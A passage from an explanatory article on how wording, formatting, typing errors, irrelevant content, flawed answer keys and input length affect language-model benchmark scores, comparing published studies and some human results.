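which is 50% for an item the model gets right half the time, 18% at p = 0.9 and 2% at p = 0.99. A flip rate therefore needs a comparison with the rate for an unchanged prompt. Even at a temperature of zero, a model that is almost undecided between two answers may switch at the slightest change in the text.

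In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark. They asked each question 100 times with each prompt to reduce the effect of chance. Asking politely instead of giving an order raised scores on some questions and lowered them on others, but made little difference to the overall score.

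Testers who mainly want to know which model is best can look at the ranking instead. Kendall's tau compares the order of the models under two wordings:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of models that keep their order, and D is the number that swap. τ is 1 if no pairs swap and 0.9 if 5% of them do.

### The early findings

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as the separators, spacing and capital letters. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. This was the largest spread they found between the best and worst formats, so it isn't the typical effect of a small change such as an added line break. The paper made many researchers distrust scores from a single prompt.

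The following year, in *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and found that the ranking of 20 models depended on the wording. A company could, in principle, choose the wording that makes its own model look best, and readers couldn't tell from the scores.

Rankings held up much better when Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased the questions. Tau between the original and paraphrased rankings of their 34 models was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. The two results are compatible because an instruction applies to a whole test, so one that suits a particular model raises that model's score on every item. When each question is paraphrased separately, gains on some questions offset losses on others. The models' average scores also ranged from 24% to 87%, and a change of a few points won't reverse the order of two models that are 30 points apart.

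### Paraphrasing whole benchmarks

Models mostly scored lower on the paraphrased questions. Lunardi and colleagues drew one version of each question at random, scored the resulting test, and repeated this 1,000 times. On the original MMLU test, 28 of the 34 models scored above the middle half of those 1,000 scores, five scored within it and one scored below it. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, scores appear to have fallen from 59% on the original questions to 54% on the paraphrases, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same questions.

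On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of a question 70% to 85% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The researchers always took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so random sampling can't explain the cases where the answer changed.

A model can be consistent but inaccurate, however. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, which is what would happen if each of them picked the same option number every time. That would make them perfectly robust to paraphrase but useless. Among the larger models the correlation was +0.79, so the more accurate models also tended to be more consistent.

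Navarro Carranza found drops of a similar size with about 300 questions from each of two sets of school science questions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on the easier set and from 89% to 83% on the harder one. Mistral-7B's fell from 84% to 74% on the easier set and from 75% to 69% on the harder one. Some answers changed from wrong to right, but more changed from right to wrong.

One possible cause is memory, as with the riddles, because old benchmarks may be in the training data. Lunardi and colleagues suspect this because more models lost points on the older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the correlation (−0.33) was far from statistically significant. The other possible cause is that the paraphrases were worse questions. If GPT-4o mini left out a detail, people would lose points too, but neither experiment tested people. The GSM8K figures in *Revealing what benchmark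 scores hide* suggest that the original wording doesn't always have an advantage.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer immediately. When Lunardi and colleagues let them write out their reasoning first, accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency fell by about 7%. Many of the models couldn't reliably write out their reasoning, so we can infer little from this about later reasoning models.

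### Names, numbers and spreadsheets

Han and colleagues report much larger effects from replacing a name or a dollar sign, even though this is a smaller change than a paraphrase. Their flip rate is the share of all pairs in which the model solved the original problem but failed the variant.

| Model | All pairs | Names replaced | Numbers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
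| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

The 63.1% figure is hard to believe as a measure of arithmetic. It means Mistral-7B solved at least 63.1% of the original problems in that group and at most 36.9% of the variants, a drop of at least 26 points from changes like writing "dollars" instead of a dollar sign. The marking program looked for the final number after four hash signs. Han and colleagues don't separate wrong calculations from answers the program failed to read, so some of these flips may be marking errors.

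The researchers also looked inside the models for the cause. A model passes text through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these three, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the one before. For each model, the researchers reran 60 failed variants. At one layer at a time, they took the numbers the model had computed for the original problem and substituted them wherever the two texts differed. This restored the correct answer in 43 of the 60 cases for Llama-3-8B, three for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. The error seems to pass through a few identifiable layers in Llama but to be spread out in the other two models. The best repair based on these findings fixed only 12.2% of Llama's failures.

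The easiest problems in StateBench are those in which no value ever changes. Small models solved almost all of them in a format borrowed from RULER, an older test of finding facts in long texts, but did little better than chance when the same problems were about spreadsheet cells. This is surprising because the RULER format scatters the updates among lines of an unrelated essay, which should make them harder to follow. The models may have seen similar text in training, but the experiment didn't test this.

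Models with 7 billion parameters also handled longer lists in the RULER format than in the others. The benchmark's main results for these models use the best of the six formats for each model. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a model can do, but it hides how much the score depends on the format.

### Errors in reading the answer

Some of the sensitivity in these experiments comes from the marking program. Suppose the program takes the first capital letter in a reply as the chosen option. It would then read "Answer: C" as A. If a new wording merely prompted the model to introduce its answer this way, the resulting drop in score would look like a loss of ability.

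Navarro Carranza wrote a stricter program to avoid this mistake, but still suspected that the rigid answer format caused some of the errors. The prompt could ask for a letter and a one- or two-sentence explanation in a machine-readable form, but the software cut off every reply after 32 tokens.

In *Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the problem comes from the way answers are marked. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Scores varied a good deal between templates when answers were marked by rigid matching. When a second language model marked the same kind of answers for their meaning, scores varied much less and the models' rankings agreed better across templates. Scoring by the probabilities a model gives to the answer options also exaggerated the differences, and Lunardi and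 colleagues used a similar method.

Hua and colleagues concluded that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their result makes the older scores hard to interpret, because a ten-point drop could reflect lost ability or answers the scoring failed to recognise, and readers can't tell which from a published average. The result doesn't prove that every answer the second model accepted was right, since a lenient marker would also make scores more alike.

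### Stronger models and steadier scores

*LinAlg-Bench* (2026) presents problems about matrices (grids of numbers) in three notations: the typesetting language LaTeX, nested lists and a plain table. The notation made almost no difference to scores on problems with four-by-four matrices. On 30 problems with five-by-five matrices, Gemini got all 30 right in every notation and GPT-4o got none right in any. The notation affected only the models that scored between these extremes, and one that raised a model's score could lower another's.

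The benchmark paper's explanation is that notation matters only when a problem nearly fills a model's working memory. Floor and ceiling effects would produce the same pattern. Either way, experiments will show more sensitivity when the test is moderately difficult for the models than when it is easy, and most of the alarming results come from moderately difficult tests.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) measured this more precisely with the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eight reasoning models answered the same questions with three different prompts. The first just asked for the answer. The second told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and explained how to eliminate wrong options. The third demanded only a single letter. The table shows the scores of five of the models on 1,037 questions from ten older tests.

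| Model | Plain request | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |

None of the eight models' scores differed significantly between prompts, but small or noisy experiments often miss real differences. Ku therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of two points or more between two prompts. The data ruled this out in all nine comparisons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, in four for QwQ-32B, and in none for the two small models. The small models' averages hardly changed, but they were near the middle of the scale, where scores are noisier, so the test couldn't rule out a two-point difference.

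Ku's experiment also shows that chance can easily look like prompt sensitivity. On a single test of 77 questions, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2% with the plain request and 70.1% when it had to give only a letter. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.010), but it disappeared on the 1,037 questions. With eight models tested, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 8% of the time.

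A high score also limits how many answers can flip between right and wrong when the prompt changes. GPT-5 got 1.2% of the questions wrong with one prompt and 1.4% with another, so at most 2.6% of its answers can have flipped. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B's average was almost as steady, but with its lower scores, up to 85% could have flipped.

These results apply to the instructions around a question. Ku didn't paraphrase the questions themselves, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 would be equally steady if the questions were reworded. The ten older tests may also have been in the models' training data, and a model that remembers an answer will probably give it whatever the prompt. The 77-question test avoids this problem because it came out after the training data of all eight models ended.

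### Getting it right every time

A model that scores 97% may still be unreliable if nobody can predict which questions it will miss. To measure this, Google researchers released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026, a benchmark of 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four. In one prompt, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic. Changing the objects can change the correct answer, so these variations are looser than paraphrases.

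To pass a family of four prompts, a model has to answer each prompt correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but passed 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of the prompts correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of the families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

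This fall combines the effects of repeating a prompt and varying it, and the headline figures don't separate the two. If all 16 answers were independent and each had a 97% chance of being right, a model would pass about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The five models did much better, so their errors must cluster in certain families.

Suppose instead that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so repetition doesn't lower its score. If it fails 3% of the prompts, it fails at most 12% of the families, which happens when each failed prompt belongs to a different family. It therefore passes at least 88%. The five models averaged slightly less than that, which suggests that repetition accounts for at least part of the fall. Comparing the share of single prompts that a model got right on all four tries with the share of whole families it passed would show how large that part is.

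Most of the errors had little to do with language. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79 of the 136 families include an image. Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, including misjudged positions or directions (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). A model may make these mistakes however the question is phrased.

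According to Faisal, four people tried each original question, and it stayed in the exam only if at least three got it right. The people averaged 90.8% on one attempt. The best models made fewer errors on a single try, although their scores also cover the variations. Faisal reports no human scores for the variations or for repeated attempts. If people's errors were independent, they would get 16 answers right in a row only about 21% of the time. Their real result would almost certainly be better, since people's mistakes cluster too, but these figures don't show whether it would be above or below 86%.

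Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions in a way that favours people. Each original question had to be one that most people could answer and that at least one of five earlier models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got wrong at least once in four tries. A set of questions that people often miss and models never do would instead make the models look more reliable than people.

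## Unclear questions, typing errors and irrelevant sentences

A good paraphrase is as easy to understand as the original question, but many real questions are hard to understand to begin with. A question is clear if a competent reader can tell what it means and the text allows only one answer. The table shows four possible flaws in the baker's problem, and a fifth case in which the question is fine but the official answer is wrong.

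| Defect | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls. She sells 5. How many does she have left? | 91 or 3, depending on the reading |
| Missing information | A baker makes 12 trays of rolls and sells 70 rolls. How many does she have left? | Nobody can tell |
| Surface errors | A bakre makes 12 tryas of rolls. Each tray hold 8 rolls. She sels 70. How many does she have left? | 26 |
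| Irrelevant content | The plain problem, with the added sentence "Her shop opened 15 years ago." | 26 |
| Wrong answer key | The plain problem, with 36 as the official answer | 26, which the marker counts as wrong |

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a 2026 paper, describes an ambiguous request as one that leaves open which problem the user means. An underspecified request states the problem clearly but omits something the solver needs. Both leave the answer open, but missing information is harder to notice. An attentive reader can find both readings of an ambiguous sentence in its wording, whereas nothing in the text marks a missing fact, and a model can fill in a plausible value without mentioning it.

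### Noticing that something is missing

Models are good at spotting a missing number in a school math problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini on variants of 100 problems from GSM8K. A language model wrote the variants, and 4,473 of them passed automatic checks and were used in the test. Some variants had no answer, and the right response was to point this out. The models did this 92% to 95% of the time when a variant left out essential information.

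They did much worse when the problem rested on an impossible premise, such as the baker selling 120 of her 96 rolls. Three of the models flagged only 7% or 8% of these cases and did the calculation in the rest. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four at arithmetic, flagged 47%. The models could still do the calculation with an absurd number, but not with a missing one. That is a more likely explanation than the prompt's request for a final number, which may have encouraged them to give one but didn't stop them from reporting missing information. GPT-4o mini marked these responses, and Golsefid did not compare its marks with human marks.

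Schoolchildren make a similar mistake. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* (Hickendorff, 2021) describes earlier research that used this problem: Brian lives 17 km from school and Sylvia lives 8 km from the same school, so how far apart do they live? Pupils with plenty of practice tend to subtract and answer 9. The distance could be anything from 9 to 25 km, because Brian and Sylvia may live in different directions from the school. Like the models, the pupils could put the numbers into a familiar calculation. We can't measure differential sensitivity from their answers, because nobody gave the pupils and the models the same problems.

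Requests for a research report are harder still, because a model can always write something even when details are missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed details from users' requests to agents that search for sources and write up what they find. The answers got worse for a large proportion of the requests. GPT-5.4 mini classified the agents' behaviour as not noticing the gap, noticing it and making an assumption, or asking the user. Not noticing was the most common behaviour for every agent. Agents that did notice usually stated an assumption and carried on, which did not reliably improve the answer.

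A model may have the information it needs to recognise that a question is incomplete and still not act on it. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect questions that lacked necessary information. The probes' AUROC scores on mathematics problems ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. A score of 0.77 means that the probe will rate a randomly chosen incomplete question as more likely to lack information than a randomly chosen complete one 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a paper on ambiguity, similarly reports in its title that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

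Getting a model to ask for clarification at the right moment doesn't solve the problem, however. Kamiński's team used a probe to decide when a model should hold back its answer and ask a question, which a simulated user then answered. Across four models, this did not reliably improve on letting the model respond as usual. The method did almost as well as a version that was told which questions were incomplete, so better detection would have added little. The team concluded that most of the remaining difficulty was in how the models used the clarification.

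### Restoring the missing details

The most direct way to measure how much vagueness lowers scores is to rewrite the vague questions clearly and test again. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), GPT-5.1 rewrote vague questions about images so that a reader could understand them without any other context. Its instructions were to add essential context, keep the original scope and not answer the question. Such a rewrite can easily give the solver too much help. If it names an object that the solver was supposed to recognise, the score will rise partly because the question has become easier.

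Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, avoided part of this problem by generating both versions from templates. They replaced one stated detail with something the solver had to infer from the rest of the text, but kept the answer the same. In the baker's problem, this would be like writing "two rows of four" instead of "8". Another test kept every detail but shuffled the sentences. Each prompt contained several problems of the same kind, and the model had to solve only one of them. The table shows the average accuracy of five open models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters.

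| Task | Detail stated | Detail to infer | Sentences in order | Shuffled within each problem | Shuffled across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 88.9% | 81.0% | 89.5% | 76.3% | 55.1% |
| Following a chain of changes | 91.3% | 54.4% | 97.9% | 95.4% | 83.7% |
| Analogies | 48.6% | 37.3% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 18.5% |

The detail columns show that stating the detail outright, instead of leaving the solver to infer it, raised accuracy on the chains by 37 points. But inferring the detail adds a step to the solution, so some of the difference may be due to complexity.

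Most people would also struggle with several word problems whose sentences had been mixed together, so the shuffling results may not show a weakness specific to small models. Gupta and colleagues report results only for models. Simpler language helped English learners in the school tests that Sato and colleagues ran, which is some evidence that people find unclear wording difficult, but those pupils were reading complete problems in a second language.

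### Wrong answer keys

A clear question can still produce a misleading score if its official answer is wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the limit of what experts can answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the benchmark's physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense.

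A physicist who answered all 99 questions correctly would therefore score about 84%. If a test-taker can solve a share p of the questions, and a share e of the keys are wrong, the expected score is

p(1 − e)

as long as the wrong keys are spread evenly and nobody happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. The loss is p × e, so it grows with ability. With e at 16%, someone who can solve 90% of the questions loses about 14 points, and someone who can solve half of them loses 8. If the stronger test-taker is a model and the weaker one is a person, the wrong keys will narrow the gap between them even though they affect both in the same way. Memorisation would have the opposite effect, because a model that had seen the official answers in training could get credit for the 16 mistakes.

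The 16% is based on only 99 questions, so its margin of error is about 7 points either way. It also may not apply to the rest of the exam, because the reviewers had selected text-only questions that needed several steps of physical reasoning and had an exact answer.

Yeadon and colleagues also dropped 11 questions because of other faults. Some had more than one defensible answer. One question was about how long a material lasts under repeated stress, but it didn't give the maximum number of cycles needed to answer it. The official answer used 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. A model that used 1 million would be marked wrong without having made a mistake in physics.

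### Typing errors and clumsy wording

Golsefid's experiment also tested misspellings and other damage to the text, at five levels of severity. To summarise the results, Golsefid gave more weight to questions that had changed more. The weight of variant i is

w_i = 1 − 2M_i / T_i

where M_i is the number of characters that match the original and T_i is the combined length of the two texts. The summary score, which Golsefid calls stability, is

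stability = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

where c_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A variant with a weight of 0.4 counts four times as much as one with a weight of 0.1.

| Model | Accuracy on the originals | Stability with typing errors | Stability with irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 85.3% | 68.3% |
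| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 47.2% | 72.9% |

Typing errors made no real difference to the scores of the two strongest models, but Phi-4-mini lost 25 points. Differences of a point or two mean little here, partly because the figures for the originals are unweighted and the automatic checks removed more variants of some problems than of others.

In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) compared typing errors with unclear wording. They had GPT-4o rewrite 33 undergraduate thermodynamics questions in moderately and severely degraded forms, then answer every version ten times.

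| What changed | Original | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and accuracy of the wording | 52% | 40% | 43% |
| Spelling and punctuation | 52% | 52% | 41% |
| Technical terms | 52% | 53% | 49% |

A few typing errors had little effect on GPT-4o's score, but many errors lowered it, and the score fell 12 points as soon as the wording became vague. One severely unclear question was which kind of gas process "does it when" certain quantities change. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the severely unclear version than on the moderately unclear one, but that difference could be chance. The 12-point drop is too large to come from random variation between runs, though it is only about four questions out of 33, and other questions might have given a different result.

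A question can be grammatically complex without being vague, because a long sentence can still have only one clear answer. Geißler and colleagues counted between 1 and 20 clauses in each original question and its answer options, and found no significant relationship between the number of clauses and the average accuracy of the models they tested. With so few questions, though, they could easily have missed a weak relationship.

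A single stray word can lower a model's score when the model can't reason before answering. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added one random word, such as "banana" or "giraffe", to the end of 900 questions from three benchmarks and required seven models to reply with a single token. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 60.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 59.1% to 45.9%. The study was mainly about rude words, but the random words lowered these two models' accuracy slightly more than the strongest insults did.

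When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The large falls occurred when models had to answer in a single token, which left no room for working on GSM8K, one of the three benchmarks. Because this restriction is unusual, the falls are weak evidence of how "banana" would affect a model in ordinary use.

All three experiments tested only models, so they don't show whether people would do better than GPT-4o on a badly misspelled thermodynamics question. The earlier finding that typing errors don't change people's answers was about opinion polls, so it doesn't show this either.

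### Three kinds of irrelevant content

Researchers have used three kinds of irrelevant content, which test rather different things: a clause that looks like part of the problem, a remark about something else, and many unrelated documents.

In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems to make a benchmark called GSM-IC. They found that even one such sentence could make a model fail a problem it had solved before. The following year, Mirzadeh and colleagues made GSM-NoOp, in which the added text seems more relevant. In the baker's problem, such a clause might say that ten of the rolls were slightly smaller than the others. Size doesn't change the number of rolls, but a solver who expects to use every number may subtract ten. Adding one such clause lowered the accuracy of models of the time by up to 65%.

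Later experiments also added irrelevant material to problems. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one to four irrelevant details to school problems in Bangla and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 often used the details in their reasoning and reached wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues found that extra material did most harm when it competed with the information the solver needed. Adding other word problems on the same topic but with a different operation lowered accuracy, whereas similar material did no harm in the chain-following task, where the names in the question showed which chain to follow.

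*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) introduced a way to control the amount of distraction precisely. Each problem in its benchmark, GSM-DC, starts as a graph whose points are quantities and whose arrows show how they depend on each other. In the baker example, arrows would run from the number of trays and the rolls per tray to the total, and from the total to the rolls left over. A program marks the path that leads to the answer and turns the quantities outside that path, such as the price of flour, into distracting sentences. Researchers can then vary the number of distractions and the number of solution steps independently, and check each step the model takes.

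Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for unrelated remarks that would cause models to make mistakes. In their method, CatAttack, GPT-4o repeatedly altered problems that DeepSeek V3 could solve until V3 got them wrong. This worked for 574 of 1,618 problems, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 also got 114 of the altered problems wrong. People then checked the alterations and found that about 40% had changed the problem's meaning. From the rest, the researchers picked three additions that would fit any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question such as "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

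The widely quoted claim that these additions tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5% on 225 new problems, is at best an exaggeration. The 4.5% counts a problem as a failure if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer, so each problem had three chances to count as a failure. If R1 gets 1.5% of answers wrong at random, three attempts at the unchanged problem would include at least one error about 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). The same calculation for a smaller model trained on R1's answers gives 8.2%, close to the reported 8.0%. Real errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, so the true figures for three unchanged attempts would be lower than these estimates.

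The effect differed between additions. The advice about saving multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7 and the suggested answer multiplied it by 2.0, while the fact about cats left it unchanged (1.0). The two additions that raised the error rate both contained a number. A suggested answer also isn't really irrelevant, since a person might reasonably take it as a hint from the examiner. Rajeev and colleagues state that people ignore such remarks when told to solve the problem, but they present this as an assumption of their study design.

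Adding whole irrelevant documents lowers scores the most. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) put a GSM8K question at the start of the prompt, then filled up to 90% of the model's maximum input with Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles. Ten models' scores on 56 questions fell by an average of 56 percentage points. The score of the reasoning model o1-preview fell by 3.6 percentage points, or two questions.

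Much of this fall came from models failing to give a usable answer, which happened about 30% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 8B failed on every question, often repeating itself endlessly, so its 75-point loss doesn't show whether it confused the documents with the problem. The prompt also falsely introduced the documents as context that the solver "may find useful", and it was so long that the effect of irrelevance can't be separated from the effect of length. When the same researchers added only a few harmless details to the question itself, scores fell by 7 points on average.

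### Do irrelevant numbers mislead people?

Irrelevant numbers can also lower people's scores. Muth (1992), in *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems*, gave 140 American eighth graders problems with and without unnecessary information, and they solved fewer of the problems that had it. Wang (2016), in *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, studied 140 younger pupils at risk of difficulties in mathematics and found that their performance depended partly on where the irrelevant information appeared in the problem.

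More recent experiments found small effects. Hickendorff tested 444 Dutch pupils aged roughly eight to twelve. In one problem, 684 contestants took part in a cycling race and 248 dropped out. The altered version added that the contestants came from 10 countries. With the extra number, accuracy fell from 48.8% to 45.0% on one-step problems and from 35.6% to 32.2% on two-step problems. Neither drop was statistically significant, though scores were lower in all four school years for both kinds of problem. Hickendorff suggests that Dutch pupils may be unusually well prepared because their lessons include many realistic situations.

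Adults make fewer mistakes, but the pattern is similar. In *When Does the Story Matter?* (Di Lonardo Burr, Turner and colleagues, 2021), 359 Canadian students answered multiplication problems. They made errors on 5.4% of the problems that mentioned an irrelevant number and on 4.6% of those that had a word such as "some" in its place. This difference was significant in one statistical test, but another test favoured no effect. The researchers had excluded 64 students who got fewer than half of all the problems right, and they might have been the easiest students to mislead.

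These human results can be set beside Golsefid's results for irrelevant sentences.

| Test-takers | Without | With | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch pupils, one step | 48.8% | 45.0% | −3.8 | −0.15 |
| Dutch pupils, two steps | 35.6% | 32.2% | −3.4 | −0.15 |
| Canadian students | 95.4% | 94.6% | −0.8 | −0.17 |
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% | −1.4 | −0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% | +0.4 | +0.08 |
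| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 68.3% | −21.0 | −1.35 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% | +0.6 | +0.03 |

The changes in human scores differ greatly in percentage points but are almost the same in log-odds, as we would expect if an irrelevant number adds a similar amount of difficulty for children and adults. GPT-4o mini was far more sensitive than either group on both scales. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4-mini were not measurably affected. The two scales give different results for o4-mini, but it got only about six of 300 answers wrong on the original problems, so its change in log-odds is very uncertain.

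Subtracting one row from another wouldn't measure the difference in sensitivity, because the problems were different and Golsefid added whole sentences, sometimes several. The results do suggest that some models no longer show the large drops in score seen in 2023 and 2024. But o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are from 2025, and none of these experiments tested a leading model of late 2026.

### Is the question at fault?

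If a question has one right answer despite its typing errors or irrelevant sentences, a test-taker who gets it wrong has made a mistake. In a mathematics test, they may have misread the question, and whether that should count against them depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the question allows several answers but the answer key accepts only one, a wrong mark may show only that the test-taker interpreted the question differently from the examiner.

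Pupils learn that every schoolbook problem has an answer and that the teacher expects a number, so "9 km" is a reasonable guess for the problem about Brian and Sylvia, even if it isn't well founded. A model that has to return a final number is in the same position. Outside a test, a pupil or a model could ask where the two children live, and a person who needed the distance for a real journey probably would.

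A tester can allow for this by accepting a clarifying question, or any defensible answer if the test-taker states the assumption behind it. The physicist's choice of 1 million cycles would then be correct. But a model that asked for clarification every time would get full marks on the unclear questions, so the test also needs clear questions on which asking for clarification loses marks. The tester must also answer the clarifying questions, because a test-taker who asks the right one may still misuse the reply.

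## Length of the input

A prompt can get longer while the problem stays the same. A tester can put thirty pages on the history of bread in front of an arithmetic problem about a baker's sales, or enlarge a picture puzzle from a 10-by-10 grid to a 20-by-20 grid by doubling every row and column. These changes test the effect of length better than changes that also add work. If a longer prompt asks for the total sales of 500 bakers, the solver has more to add up as well as more to read, and either could lower the score. Extra instructions also lengthen a prompt, but each one adds a requirement that the answer must meet.

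The inputs in these experiments range from a few thousand tokens to more than 100,000. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 128,000 tokens is about 96,000 words, the length of a novel.

### Hiding a fact in a long text

The standard filler experiment is the needle-in-a-haystack test. Testers insert a short fact, such as a "magic number" of 12345, into a long text about something else, often a collection of essays, and ask the model a question about the fact. They repeat this with the fact near the start, in the middle and near the end, then with increasingly long texts, and plot accuracy against the number of tokens. A flat line means that length does not affect accuracy on that task.

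*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google instead of magic numbers. The model received each question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others were on related subjects. The table shows the accuracy of a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that could read up to 16,000 tokens.

| Passages | Average tokens | Answer in the first passage | Answer in a middle passage | Answer in the last passage |
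|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,475 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 2,946 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 4,419 | 73.4% | 50.9% | 63.7% |

With no passages, the model got 56.0% right from memory, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle of 20 passages. The answer's position affected the score more than the number of passages did. Tripling the number of passages lowered the score by 3.5 points when the answer came first, while moving the answer from the first of 30 passages to the middle lowered it by 22.5 points.

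Liu and colleagues also tried putting the question both before and after the text, because a model can't use a question it hasn't reached yet. This gave almost perfect results when the task was to look up a random code in a list, but barely changed the results with the Wikipedia passages.

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, extended the method to 13 tasks and to inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. GPT-4's average score fell from 96.6% at the shortest length to 81.2% at the longest, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 96.7% to 94.4%. They defined a model's effective length as the longest input on which it still scored above 85.6%, the older Llama 2 7B's score on 4,000 tokens. GPT-4's effective length was 64,000 tokens, half the length OpenAI said it could read. The cut-off is arbitrary, and some RULER tasks get harder in other ways as they get longer. In one, the model has to find the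 most common words in a list, and a longer list requires more counting.

In most tests that hide a fact in a long text, the question repeats words from the fact, so a model can find the fact by matching them. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses facts and questions with few words in common. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden fact is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The solver has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

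Small models are very bad at finding a sentence in a long text when that sentence is hard to recognise. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens and 17.2% with 32,000. Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task from RULER, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same increase in length. The drop on NoLiMa is larger in log-odds too (−1.03 against −0.64), so the lower starting score doesn't explain the difference. Filler lowers scores more when the relevant sentence is harder to recognise.

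### Finding the text and still failing

A model that fails on a long input may not have found the relevant text, or it may have found the text but been unable to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out the first explanation. They took short problems and put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the facts and the question. They asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word in one test, and to solve the problem in another.

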